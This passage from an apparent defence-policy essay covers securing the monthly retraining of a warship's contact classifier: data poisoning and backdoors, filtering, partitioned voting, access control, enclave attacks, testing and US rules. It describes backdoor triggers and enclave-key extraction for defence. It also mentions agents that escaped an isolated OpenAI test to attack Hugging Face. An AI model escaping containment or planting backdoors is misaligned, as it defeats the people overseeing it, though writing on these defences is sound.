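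Experiments with other kinds of data are smaller, but some use data closer to what a ship's sensors collect. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) tested systems that decide whether a camera sees a live face or a fake such as a photograph. The poisoned systems accepted fakes that carried the trigger, but their overall accuracy hardly fell, so an administrator watching the accuracy would probably have missed the attack. The attack worked less well on some detection methods than on others, so a navy has reason to test its own model instead of relying on a general figure.

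*Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) describes an attack on radio receivers that identify how a signal encodes information, a task related to a warship's electronic surveillance. The attacker changes the strength of parts of a signal before it enters the transmitter's amplifier, and the amplifier turns these changes into distortions that serve as the backdoor's trigger. The poisoned signals arrive over the air, as they would if an enemy staged a scene at sea. But the attack also involves changing the signals' labels to the class the attacker wants. An enemy who controlled only the transmitter would have to trick the navy's analysts into assigning that label.

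An enemy could mislead a radar classifier through the background of the images it learns from. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) studies synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes from a moving antenna into a detailed picture, and reports maps showing that a classifier relied more on the background than on the target. The paper's attack alters the images given to a finished model, so it is not poisoning. Still, a model that relies on the background could learn a false rule from genuine recordings. If an enemy flew one type of drone only over rough water for a year, the classifier might come to depend on the waves and fail to recognise the drone over a calm sea.

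None of these experiments poisoned a naval radar or sonar classifier. NCSC-NZ reports that attackers are already poisoning AI training data and that several organisations have been victims, but it names none of them.

### Filtering suspicious recordings

The NSA recommends using software that looks for statistically unusual examples and removes suspicious ones before training, and again before every retraining. These filters work well against crude poisoning, such as a recording of a drone labelled "fishing boat", because the recording is very different from the others with that label. A careful enemy would make the poisoned examples look ordinary. The NSA acknowledges that even human reviewers have trouble spotting subtle edits such as hidden watermarks.

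Filters can also delete recordings of rare threats. Suppose the archive holds 100,000 recordings and 40 of them show a drone that appeared last month. Those 40 are unusual because the drone is new, so a filter that deletes the most unusual 1% of the archive may delete all of them. The new model would then miss the drone that the navy ordered the retraining to detect.

A better filter would send unusual recordings to people for review. Reviewing one per cent of the archive, or 1,000 recordings, at five minutes each would take an analyst about 83 hours, or two working weeks. Later reviews could concentrate on new recordings, since most of the archive stays the same from month to month. *SAGE* (2026) instead starts from verified examples and uses similarity to them to clean the rest. For a drone first seen last month, though, the navy would have few verified examples.

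### Comparing separately trained models

Another defence is to train several models and look for disagreement. Rowe trained eight standard types of model on the ship-tracking data to predict a ship's type from ten features of its track. When he altered the inputs by varying amounts, the accuracy of a simple neural network fell sharply, while that of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, never dropped below 99.7%. Rowe argues that an adversary will find it hard to fool more than one type of model with the same data, so disagreement between models is a useful warning of tampering.

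The test has two limitations when applied to the frigate. Its data included few military ships, which were among the four classes the models found hardest. Rowe also altered the inputs to trained models rather than poisoning their training. His argument assumes the models learned from trusted data. If all eight learn from the same poisoned archive, they may agree on the wrong answer.

NCSC-NZ therefore also describes training models on different datasets or subsets. A model trained on a poisoned subset may then give different answers from the others, and engineers can investigate that subset. The agency adds that this takes more resources and may not be practical where the risk is low. A frigate's classifier is not low-risk, but a navy may not have several independent collections of recordings. If it split its archive by ship or year, the subsets would at least have been handled by partly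 different people.

### Partitioned training with a majority vote

Partitioned training extends this idea and gives a mathematical guarantee. Engineers divide the archive into 50 parts that share no recordings, train one model on each part and have the 50 models vote on every contact.

Suppose 38 models call a contact a drone and 12 call it a seabird. A poisoned sample can affect only the model that trains on it, so each sample changes at most one vote. If 12 votes switch from "drone" to "seabird", "drone" still wins 26 to 24. A thirteenth switch would produce a tie at 25 to 25. Up to 12 poisoned samples therefore cannot change the answer, however the enemy designed them.

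In general, if the leading answer has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, fewer than (*a* − *b*)/2 poisoned samples cannot change the answer. Here (38 − 12)/2 is 13, so the limit is 12. A closer vote gives less protection, and at 27 to 23 the limit is one. The guarantee covers only the influence of poisoned samples, and the 38 models can still be wrong for ordinary reasons.

It also depends on how the engineers divide the archive. If they spread the 2,250 pictures from one encounter staged by the enemy evenly over the 50 parts, each model would train on 45 of them, and that one encounter could sway the whole vote. Every picture from an encounter must go to the same part, so that the encounter counts as one sample. The models also must not share anything that an attacker could tamper with. If all 50 started from the same downloaded weights, a backdoor in those weights could affect every vote.

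The enemy would probably need many more than 13 samples, since one is seldom enough to corrupt a model. Souly and colleagues found that 100 samples failed and 250 succeeded. If those results carried over, corrupting 13 models would take between 1,300 and 3,250 samples, all in the right parts.

Each model is less accurate because it learns from only 2% of the archive. Navies have published no figures for this loss of accuracy. If we assume that a model's error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of training data, a model with a 2% error rate after training on all 100,000 recordings would have a rate of about 14% after training on 2,000. Voting corrects many of these errors if the models make them on different contacts. It helps little with contacts that are hard for most of the models, and those are probably the ones that matter most in a fight. The ship also has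 to run 50 models instead of one. Fifty networks of 12,705 weights each take up only 2.5 megabytes, but 50 large image models could be too much for the ship to run.

Splitting the data reduces accuracy most for rare threats. If the 40 recordings of the new drone fall into the 50 parts at random, about 22 models will train on none of them, and most of the others will train on only one or two. For the vote to identify the drone, at least 26 of the remaining 28 models would have to learn to recognise it from those few examples.

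The navy could give all 40 recordings to every model. Each model would then have enough examples to learn from, but the guarantee would no longer cover those recordings, because one poisoned recording could influence all 50 votes. Analysts would have to check them by hand, using evidence from other sensors, other ships and any wreckage, which is feasible for 40 recordings but not for 100,000.

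## Retraining in a secure cloud and controlling who has access

After the engineers have checked the example frigate's recordings, they retrain the classifier on them. Anyone who controls the computers used for retraining can change the classifier's weights without altering a recording. A navy therefore has to decide where retraining takes place, what software may run there and who may log in.

### The retraining environment

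Retraining many models takes a lot of computing for a few days each month and little in between. A cloud suits this pattern because customers can use as many of the provider's computers as they need. For classified recordings, the navy would need a part of the cloud with no connection to the internet. Files would enter only through the quarantine machines, and only finished models would leave. The navy should also try to break out of this network, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test that OpenAI meant to isolate.

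Engineers often start from a base model, which somebody else has trained on a broader task, and use libraries of ready-made code. Both should come from an approved list that gives the hash of each version. For base models, the NSA advises customers to consider requiring a formal certificate that the product is free from known compromised data. A developer who has missed any poisoning can sign that honestly, so the certificate offers little assurance against a careful attack.

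Each training job should run on a temporary machine that the system builds from a signed template and deletes afterwards. An intruder who breaks into one machine loses access when it is deleted and has to break in again during the next job. This does not help if the intruder has altered the template, because every later machine is built from it.

Trainers should submit each job as a file that names the data, code and settings, rather than type commands on the training machines. The system should log who submitted each job and when, and keep the logs on a separate system where neither the trainers nor the cloud's administrators can delete entries.

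Finished weights go into a model registry, a catalogue of every version and its status. According to GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’*, Captain Jon Haase, who managed the U.S. Navy's mine-hunting underwater drones, expected to need many models and a registry to track which one suits which waters. The frigate's classifier alone would need 360 entries. The registry needs as much protection as the recordings. The NSA advises organisations to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input, and the same reasoning applies to weights.

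### The record behind each set of weights

Every entry in the registry needs a record of how the weights were produced. It should contain the hashes of the recordings, the labels, the code, the libraries and the starting weights, along with the settings, the type of processor and the name of the person who submitted the job. It should also include the seed, the number that the training software uses to generate its random shuffle of the recordings. With these records, the navy can find every update that used a library later found to contain malicious code.

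A second team could repeat the run from this record and compare hashes, but the new weights often differ slightly because computers round their results and the order of the additions affects the rounding. For example, on a computer that keeps only four digits, adding 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 0.4 in turn. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

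Training computers keep more digits, but they still round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit of a sum. A graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most training, splits a long sum among thousands of small units and may combine their answers in whatever order they finish. If the last digit differs between two training runs, the next correction to the weights differs too, and thousands of further corrections can enlarge the difference. Even if the two resulting models behave almost identically, their hashes will not match.

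Engineers can force the additions into a fixed order. This slows training, and it usually works only with the same type of processor and the same library versions. The delay hardly matters for a network with 12,705 weights, so the navy could train such a classifier twice, on machines with different administrators, and require the two trained networks to have identical hashes. An intruder would then have to make the same change in both places or tamper with the data or code that both runs share.

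Large image models may be too slow to train this way, in which case the teams would have to compare the models' behaviour instead. If two models agree on 99.9% of 100,000 recordings, people have to review the other 100. A backdoor would not show up unless one of the recordings contained its trigger.

### Files that contain only weights

Many engineers save models with pickle, a general-purpose format of the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer, so malicious code in a model's file can run as soon as someone loads the file.

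A weights-only format such as safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, avoids this. The file begins with a short header that gives the name, size and position of each block of numbers, and the rest is the numbers. The loading program copies them into memory, and the file contains no instructions for it to execute. The program can also check that the numbers take up the right amount of space, which is exactly 50,820 bytes for the network with 12,705 weights, so the ship can reject a file where they take up more or less.

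Even with this format, an attacker can set the weights to harmful values or hide malicious code among them, although another program would have to extract and run that code. The program that loads the weights may also have faults. The code that turns the weights into a working model still has to reach the ship, but as a separate file that reviewers can read.

### Roles and permissions

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight roles for people who build machine-learning systems, from business stakeholder to security engineer, and applies them to a civilian pedestrian-detection system. It lists what each person does and needs to know. A navy also has to decide what each person cannot do, and it needs a release authority, which is not among the eight roles. The table proposes a division of access for the frigate, with a dash meaning no access.

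| Role | Training recordings | Training jobs | Test recordings | Model registry | Approval | Ship's computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data steward | Add; correct by signed entry | – | – | – | – | – |
| Trainer | Read | Submit | – | Add new models | – | – |
| Tester | Read | – | Read and add | Read; add test results | – | – |
| Release authority | Read provenance | Read logs | Read results | Read; change status | Sign | – |
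| Cloud administrator | – | Start and stop machines | – | Maintain storage without reading it | – | – |
| Supplier | – | – | – | – | – | Repairs under supervision |
| Ship's crew | Send recordings and labels | – | – | Receive approved updates | – | Install and roll back |

The table follows the principle of least privilege, which gives people and programs only the permissions their task requires, and only for as long as the task takes. A trainer needs to read the archive but doesn't need to change it. The training job should be able to open only the recordings it lists.

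Separation of duties means dividing a dangerous task so that nobody can complete it alone. Suppose that in any year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the holder of a given post works for an enemy. If one person could both train and approve a model, the chance that an enemy agent would hold that post at some point in thirty years would be 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3%. If it took two people with independent loyalties, the chance that both were disloyal in any given year would be one in a million, or about 0.003% over thirty years.

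A small navy may have to give some people two roles. Trainer and tester should stay apart, because a trainer who can see the test recordings can adjust the model until it passes. The same goes for cloud administrator and release authority. (The next sections but one deal with the keys and with how several people approve an update jointly.)

Older networks often trusted anyone who had got inside. Under zero trust, which the NSA also recommends, the system checks who is making each request, from which machine and for what purpose. A trainer's stolen password would be useless on an unregistered laptop, and on a registered one it would still not let the thief change a label.

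### Digital escorts in the Pentagon's cloud

In July 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held the most sensitive kind of unclassified data. The department requires people who handle its most sensitive data to be American citizens, nationals or permanent residents, so Microsoft had the engineers work through "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances. An engineer took on a repair request, met an escort online and sent commands, which the escort entered into the government's cloud.

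The engineers had no direct access, two people took part in every change, and the system could check the identity and clearance of whoever entered each command. The arrangement formally satisfied all the principles above, but many escorts could not tell what the commands did. One contractor advertised the job starting at $18 an hour, with a clearance as the main requirement and technical skills only preferred. A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the scheme said that escorts would not know if a script with a harmless name did something malicious.

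That contractor's team of about fifty escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month. If that means fewer than a thousand, each escort averaged fewer than twenty a month, or at most about one per working day. Lack of skill was therefore probably a bigger problem than lack of time.

Microsoft told ProPublica that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems and that an internal review also screened requests. Nobody has shown publicly that an engineer abused the arrangement. Microsoft also said it had disclosed the practice to the government, but a security plan that ProPublica later obtained did not mention foreign engineers.

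In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon had ended the practice, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems*. ProPublica reported that new rules in September required escorts to be technically qualified in the system they give access to, and required logs to identify the escort, the foreign worker, the worker's country and the commands used. In December a law barred anyone based in China and other adversarial countries from the Pentagon's cloud. American guidance for repairs on government premises had already called for technically qualified escorts, so the September rules partly extended that guidance to the cloud.

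For the frigate, denying the supplier access is not enough, because suppliers will sometimes have to help with repairs by telling someone else which commands to enter. That person should be able to explain each command and should first try it on a copy of the system without secret data.

The navy should also ask the cloud provider who maintains the machines and from where, even if the cloud already has official approval. In March 2026 ProPublica reported that the American government had authorised another Microsoft cloud although its own reviewers were not confident they could assess its security. The outside firms that help vet such products work for the companies they assess.

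### The hidden dish on USS Manchester

In the other case, the senior enlisted sailor and other chiefs on the American littoral combat ship USS *Manchester* secretly installed a Starlink satellite dish on an outside deck before the ship deployed in April 2023, according to Navy Times (2024), which obtained the Navy's investigation. They used it to check sports scores, text home and watch films. KPBS (2024) puts the group at 17 chiefs on a ship that carries between 80 and 120 sailors, or roughly a seventh to a fifth of the crew.

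The commanding officer heard rumours within weeks. She and her deputy searched the inside of the ship three times and found nothing, though during one search their phones showed a network disguised as a wireless printer. The ship had no such printers for general use. On 18 August a civilian technician installing an authorised satellite system noticed the dish. The combat systems officer learned of it the same day but did not tell the commanding officer, who found out six days later. A court-martial later convicted the senior enlisted sailor, who had a background in intelligence and a degree with a concentration in information security.

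Navy Times describes no connection between the *Manchester*'s dish and the ship's own networks. If someone on the frigate linked such a dish to the classifier's computers, signatures should still prevent the installation of forged weights, but recordings and weights could leak out, and an attacker could search those computers for weaknesses. If the dish went undiscovered for as long as the *Manchester*'s did, the frigate would receive four monthly updates before anyone found it.

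The case also weakens the estimate of 0.003%, which assumed that people turn disloyal independently. The investigation found that every chief aboard knew of the dish and none reported it. Because they wanted entertainment rather than sabotage, they could recruit colleagues more easily than an enemy agent could. Still, a navy should choose people from different units, with different superiors, for duties it wants to separate. Permissions also cover only equipment that the navy knows about, so somebody has to search the ship, including its exterior, for anything else.

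### Secure enclaves

Under the access rules in the table, the cloud administrator may not read recordings. On an ordinary computer the administrator could break this rule, because whoever controls the operating system can usually inspect every program's memory. A secure enclave is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts part of the memory with keys that the operating system never receives, so only the program inside the enclave sees the data in readable form. On recent hardware this protection extends to graphics processors and the links between them and covers the model's weights, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

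The owner of the data also needs to know that the enclave is real. The processor produces a signed report on the software it is running, a step called attestation. For the frigate, it would work like this:

1. The training machine starts the approved software in an enclave.
2. The processor signs a report that includes a hash of this software.
3. The navy's storage system checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved list.
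4. If both are correct, it sends the key that decrypts the recordings.

In 2025 researchers published attacks that break this protection. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that sits between a memory module and its socket and records the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts.

The recorded traffic is encrypted, but these processors always turn the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. For example, an eavesdropper who learns that "Q7" stands for 0 and "K2" for 1 at some address can read the data whenever either appears there, without breaking the cipher. Chuang and colleagues used this weakness to recover the key an Intel processor uses to sign its reports. They could then sign false reports, and they passed Nvidia's attestation while running programs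 with no protection. Another attack, Battering RAM, extracts secrets by using a similar device to make several memory addresses lead to the same physical location (Sakurai 2026, *TEE Anchor*).

Both attacks require physical access to a machine. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). That rules out most remote intruders, but a dishonest data-centre technician might have both kinds of access. Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of their enclaves' protection. Intel has also indicated that it cannot fix existing processors with a software update, and Sakurai considers waiting for better hardware unrealistic as of 2026.

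An attacker could also buy his own server with the same kind of processor as the navy's, extract its key and use it to sign a report that the navy's storage system would accept. He would still have to connect to the isolated network, perhaps with an insider's help. The navy can block this attack by keeping a list of its processors' unique identifiers, because an extracted key is tied to the processor it came from. Sakurai's prototype puts the identifier in a certificate signed by the organisation that owns the machine, and checking it takes about five milliseconds.

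Enclaves are still useful against remote intruders and administrators who work through software, but to protect against people who can open the machine, the navy has to rely on guards, locks and rules about who may enter alone.

### Project AMMO

The U.S. Navy's best-documented effort to speed up retraining is Project AMMO, which supports underwater drones that hunt for mines. The drones' models need frequent retraining partly because the seabed differs from place to place. An official of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, gave the Red Sea and Hawaii as examples, according to Latent AI, one of the project's five suppliers.

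According to a Navy manager quoted by Domino Data Lab, another supplier, the Navy used an exercise in the autumn of 2023 to collect sensor data, train new models on a wider range of threats and send them back to the operators. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the time needed to update a model fell by 97%, from six months to a few days.

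Other accounts give different figures. Domino Data Lab now says retraining fell from twelve months to six days and deployment from six months to six days. A summary of its case study gives two weeks for each. Latent AI writes that the old process could take *up to* six months. If so, the 97% compares the new process with the slowest cases of the old one, and the typical saving was smaller.

All these figures measure time. The public accounts don't report how many mines the retrained models detected, how many rocks they misclassified as mines or how many negative flips they produced. They also don't make clear whether the few days included independent testing and security approval, which may be shorter in an exercise. A single exercise cannot show whether the Navy can repeat the pace month after month.

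The Pentagon was satisfied enough to continue the project, and Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports that its scope is expanding beyond mine hunting. For the frigate, AMMO is good evidence that a navy can retrain and redeploy a model within days, but not that the retrained model is safe to use in combat.

### Retraining ashore or on board

Retraining on the ship itself could be faster still. In *Striveworks Demonstrates Ability to Update AI Continuously at Sea*, Burgess reports that the Texas company Striveworks demonstrated software for the U.S. Navy. The company says the software delivers retrained models within hours and works across several vessels, and its chief executive says a fully tested model usually takes less than 24 hours. These are the supplier's own claims, and Burgess does not specify whether the training ran on the vessels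 or ashore. The on-board processors that Lockheed Martin plans for Aegis are still in development.

| | Ashore | On board |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days, if AMMO's pace carries over | Perhaps hours |
| Bandwidth | Recordings travel ashore and weights come back | Almost none |
| Oversight | Separate trainers, testers and release authority | A few sailors with several roles each |
| Exposure to capture | The ship carries weights and its latest recordings | It also carries the archive and the training code |

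Limited bandwidth is a weaker argument for on-board retraining than it seems, because the frigate does not need to send everything it records, even though it cannot. Forty 90-second clips of a new drone, each from one camera, total 2.25 gigabytes, which the spare 2 megabits a second would carry ashore in two and a half hours. A 51-kilobyte weights file comes back in a fraction of a second. The argument is much stronger when an enemy jams the link or the ship keeps radio silence.

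Oversight is harder to replace, because a frigate is unlikely to have a spare trainer and an independent tester aboard, let alone a release authority. Ships that retrain separately will also end up with different models. This makes a single flaw less likely to affect the whole class, but engineers ashore would have to examine ten models instead of one.

The most serious objection to retraining on board is that the ship could be captured. To learn to recognise a new drone without forgetting older threats, the model has to train on old recordings as well, so the ship would need to carry much of the archive. An enemy who seized it would learn what the whole fleet had recorded and how analysts had labelled it. A secure enclave would offer little protection, because the captor would have physical access and plenty of time. The crew could erase the keys before capture if it had enough warning.

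A compromise would be to train the model on board and have it approved ashore. The ship could carry a limited selection of old recordings, retrain the model overnight, and send the new weights and the forty clips to testers on land. This saves little time while the link works, since staff ashore could do the training too. If the link is too slow for the clips, the ship could send only the weights, and the testers could at least check them against the archive. If there is no link, the captain must choose between the old model and one that nobody outside the ship has tested.

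## Testing whether the retrained model still works

Testers now have to find out whether the example frigate's retrained classifier recognises the new drone and still recognises everything else. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that methods for testing ordinary software help only partly, because learning involves chance. Delseny and Gabreau's working group included Airbus, Thales and the DGA, the French arms procurement agency.

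The US Department of Defense's research office adds that small changes in a learned model's input often cause chaotic changes in its output. If an ordinary radar program handles a missile correctly at five miles and at ten, testers can reasonably assume it will do so at seven. No theory supports the same assumption for a learned model, so testers need many cases and several kinds of test.

### From file checks to trials at sea

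The quickest checks come first because they can stop a bad update within seconds. Software confirms that the file has the expected size, that every weight is a finite number and that the model accepts inputs in the right order and units. It then runs the model on a dozen contacts with known answers. This would expose a file in which somebody had swapped "drone" and "helicopter" in the list of possible answers, which the size check would miss. These checks catch damaged and mismatched files, but they barely test how accurately the model identifies contacts.

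Next, the testers run the old and new models on a protected set of past contacts that the trainers have never seen. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes the same separation between training and verification data. A model that fails goes back for more training or better data. This test can reveal forgetting, as when a model learns to recognise a new drone but stops recognising an old missile. It can't show how the model handles anything the fleet has never recorded.

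The new drone needs its own test because it hardly affects the overall score. If 40 of 10,000 test contacts showed the drone, a model that missed every one would lose only 0.4 percentage points. Testers set aside some drone recordings before training starts and score the model on them separately. This shows whether the retrained model recognises the drone, but not whether it would still do so if the enemy changed the drone's shape or flew it lower.

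Testers have no recordings of a hundred missiles attacking a frigate in a storm, so they have to simulate such attacks. Simulation can cover rare combinations of weather, clutter and threats, but it misses whatever its designers did not know about the threat. The U.S. Navy checks its simulations with live tests, according to GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026). Some of the test data comes from the former destroyer *Paul F. Foster*, which the Navy operates by remote control to test close-range missile defences with nobody aboard. The Navy has used the ship this way since 2006 and has no clear plan for replacing the capability. Without such a ship, the Navy would find it harder to check simulations of new missiles.

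In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the model runs on the type of computer used on the ship, connected to the real combat management software, while a generator supplies recorded or simulated sensor signals. The test can reveal errors that appear when engineers compress or convert a model for different hardware. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI systems, requires testers to consider these effects. New weights hardly change the classifier's running time, but a model that raises three times as many alarms could overload the software that ranks threats or the officers who read the list. The test misses effects that the signal generator does not reproduce, such as salt on a camera or an unexpected reflection from the ship's mast.

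Trials at sea include those effects and a real crew, but they are slow. Initial operational testing of the American carrier *Gerald R. Ford* began in August 2022 and continued until March 2025, and GAO reports it may not be complete until fiscal year 2027. Testing a whole carrier is a much larger task than testing one classifier, but a monthly cycle leaves no time for a full trial of every update. One frigate could instead run the new model in the background beside the old one and log its outputs. That would reveal problems the model has with real sensor data, but most peacetime contacts are harmless, so the log would contain little evidence of how well it classifies missiles.

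### Negative flips and the crew

Suppose the protected set contains 10,000 contacts. The old model gets 500 wrong and the new one 400, so accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. These totals do not show how many answers changed:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,350 | 150 |
| Old model wrong | 250 | 250 |

The update reduced total errors from 500 to 400. It fixed 250 errors but introduced 150 negative flips, which are contacts the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The same totals could result from anywhere between 0 and 400 negative flips, so testers need to compare the models contact by contact.

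The comparison also helps show whether the improvement is real. If the models were equally good, the 400 contacts that only one of them got right would split about 200 to 200, typically give or take 10. The actual split of 250 to 150 is far outside that range. On a test of 1,000 contacts with the same proportions, the split would be 25 to 15, which luck could easily explain.

Some errors also matter far more than others. If the 250 fixes are fishing boats that the old model classified as merchant ships, and 20 of the 150 losses are missiles that the new model classifies as birds, the navy should reject the update. Testers therefore need a separate limit on errors for each class of contact.

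Crews may notice an update's new errors more than its fixes, because they have learned from experience where the old model fails. As an invented example, suppose a crew catches 90% of errors on contacts it has learned to double-check, but only 20% on contacts where it trusts the model. With the old model, 50 of the 500 errors get past the crew. After the update, 25 of the 250 remaining old errors and 120 of the 150 new ones get past it, for a total of 145. The updated model makes a fifth fewer errors, but nearly three times as many affect the crew's decisions. The 250 fixes help little at first, because the crew keeps double-checking those contacts. The same effect appears whenever people check a model selectively.

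Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied this effect with volunteers who had to decide when to accept a simulated AI's recommendations. Partway through, the researchers replaced the AI with a more accurate one. The team's performance could get worse if the new AI made errors where the old one had been reliable. The researchers also retrained models on data about reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, and found that ordinary retraining introduced errors of this kind. Penalising new errors during training reduced them, but sometimes made the model less accurate. The volunteers did a simple artificial task, so the effect may be larger or smaller for trained sailors.

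*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) reduced negative flips in image classifiers by training the new model to imitate the old one, especially on examples the old one had got right. But the frigate's new model might then also copy any behaviour that an attacker had hidden in the old one.

Even a good update will cause some negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The crew should therefore receive a short list of the contacts on which the new model does worse, because monthly updates give them only a few weeks to learn each model's weaknesses by experience.

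### How many trials a claim requires

Suppose the navy wants evidence that the classifier misses at most 1% of one type of missile. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the chance of *n* independent trials without a miss would be 0.99^*n*. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The testers therefore need 299 trials without a miss. The table gives the number of trials needed for other limits and for a test that allows one miss.

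| Highest acceptable miss rate | Trials needed with no miss | Trials needed if one miss is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Before they start, the testers must choose between the 299-trial test, which allows no misses, and the 473-trial test, which allows one. If they switch to the longer test after seeing a miss, they no longer have 95% confidence. The shorter test saves trials but rejects more good models. A model that misses only 0.1% of missiles would fail the shorter test about 26% of the time and the longer one about 8% of the time.

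Each threat class needs its own 299 trials, since success against one missile is weak evidence about another. Twenty classes would need 5,980 trials. The trials must also be independent. All the pictures from one encounter count as roughly one trial, because they are almost identical. Simulated trials are not fully independent either, because if the simulator makes a missile look too bright on radar, all 299 trials share that fault.

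A navy will have too few recordings of a new threat to show that the retrained model rarely misses it. If the navy has 40 recordings of a new drone and keeps 20 for testing, a model that recognises all 20 could still have a miss rate of 14%. But if the old model misses the drone almost every time, the retrained model is clearly better against it. The navy can therefore accept weak evidence about a new threat, provided it has strong evidence that the model has not become worse against the old ones.

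Even the full test lets some bad models through. If 36 of the frigate's 360 updates raised the miss rate for some missile to 1%, about two of them would pass all 299 trials for that missile by luck.

### Using one test set for 360 updates

These calculations assume that the test set has no influence on the model, which becomes less true each time the testers reuse the set. If trainers find out which contacts last month's model got wrong, they can collect similar recordings until the model passes. They can also submit several versions and keep the one with the best score, but part of its advantage will be luck.

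If 360 models all had a true error rate of 4% and made their mistakes independently, they would average 400 errors on the same 10,000 contacts, but the lowest count would be only about 340 by chance. A navy that tracked the best score so far would see steady progress even though the models were not improving. Successive versions of a real classifier share many of their errors, so the effect would be smaller.

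Research on civilian image classifiers is partly reassuring about reusing a test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set to match photographs that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that did better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones too. They attributed the fall to slightly harder pictures, not to reuse of the test set. For a warship, the greater danger may therefore be that the contacts change while the test set stays the same.

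Manual 5000.101 addresses both problems. Developers and testers share one test set, and the testers also keep an independent one that the developers never see. The independent set contains no recordings from the other sets and includes unfamiliar conditions. Testing may also include making this set more comprehensive over time, but the manual does not require it.

The frigate's navy could refresh its test set every month. Suppose the fleet records 500 new encounters a month.

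1. Before training starts, software picks 100 of them at random and seals them.
2. The testers use the sealed encounters once, on the next update, and tell the trainers only whether the model passed in each class.
3. The encounters then join the shared test set, where trainers can examine the errors.
4. After a year or two, the trainers may use them for training, and they leave the test set.

A hundred encounters are too few to establish a 1% miss rate, so the testers also need a sealed reserve of recordings of older threats. They should open the reserve in stages so that some recordings are still unseen late in the ship's life. An old missile must stay in the tests for as long as any opponent might fire it.

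A model can't learn from recordings that are held back for testing. The loss is negligible for common contacts, but for the new drone, holding back 20 of the 40 recordings halves the training material. The navy might release those 20 for training as soon as the ships have recorded replacements.

### What American rules require after a change

A navy cannot run every test at full length each month, so it has to decide how much testing each change requires. The main American rule for weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It requires the armed services to test "any changes to the system" made after initial operational testing, and new weights would count as a change. Because it covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including those on crewed ships, it probably would not apply to a model that only warns the bridge of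 fishing boats.

The directive also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI repeats this condition, according to Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*.

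Many warship defences are exempt from this senior review. The exemption covers weapons that operators supervise and that defend a crewed platform against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles. If the frigate's classifier fed such a defence, the US Navy could probably retrain it without that review, but would still have to test the result.

The directive may soon change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed by the end of September, apparently without a public revision, so the January 2023 text seems to be the latest available. Annual reviews could change the rules up to thirty times during the frigate's service.

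Manual 5000.101 is more relevant to retraining. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it suits a contact classifier. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods mature. Test plans must state when, how and how often engineers train the model, and what retesting follows. The programme manager must also define the criteria that will trigger new operational tests after the system enters service. The manual sets no sample size or limit on negative flips, so how strict the retesting is depends on the programme.

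Programmes may not always follow such guidance. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of ten officials responsible for ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Without monitoring, a programme would find it hard to tell when its own criteria for retesting had been met. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

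Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone systems bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Hegseth also asks commanders to weigh the risk of delay. The rule against repeat reviews is sensible for a new mounting bracket or a second ship with identical software. But when a model's weights change, testers can't tell whether the change creates new risk until they have compared the old and new models.

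The frigate's navy could make the amount of testing depend on the type of change:

| Change | Tests before release |
|---|---|
| New weights for the same classes, sensors and network design | File checks, protected set, sealed new encounters and an automated hardware-in-the-loop run |
| A new threat class | The same, plus simulation of the new threat and extra trials of any class that resembles it |
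| A new sensor or network design | The same, plus trials at sea |
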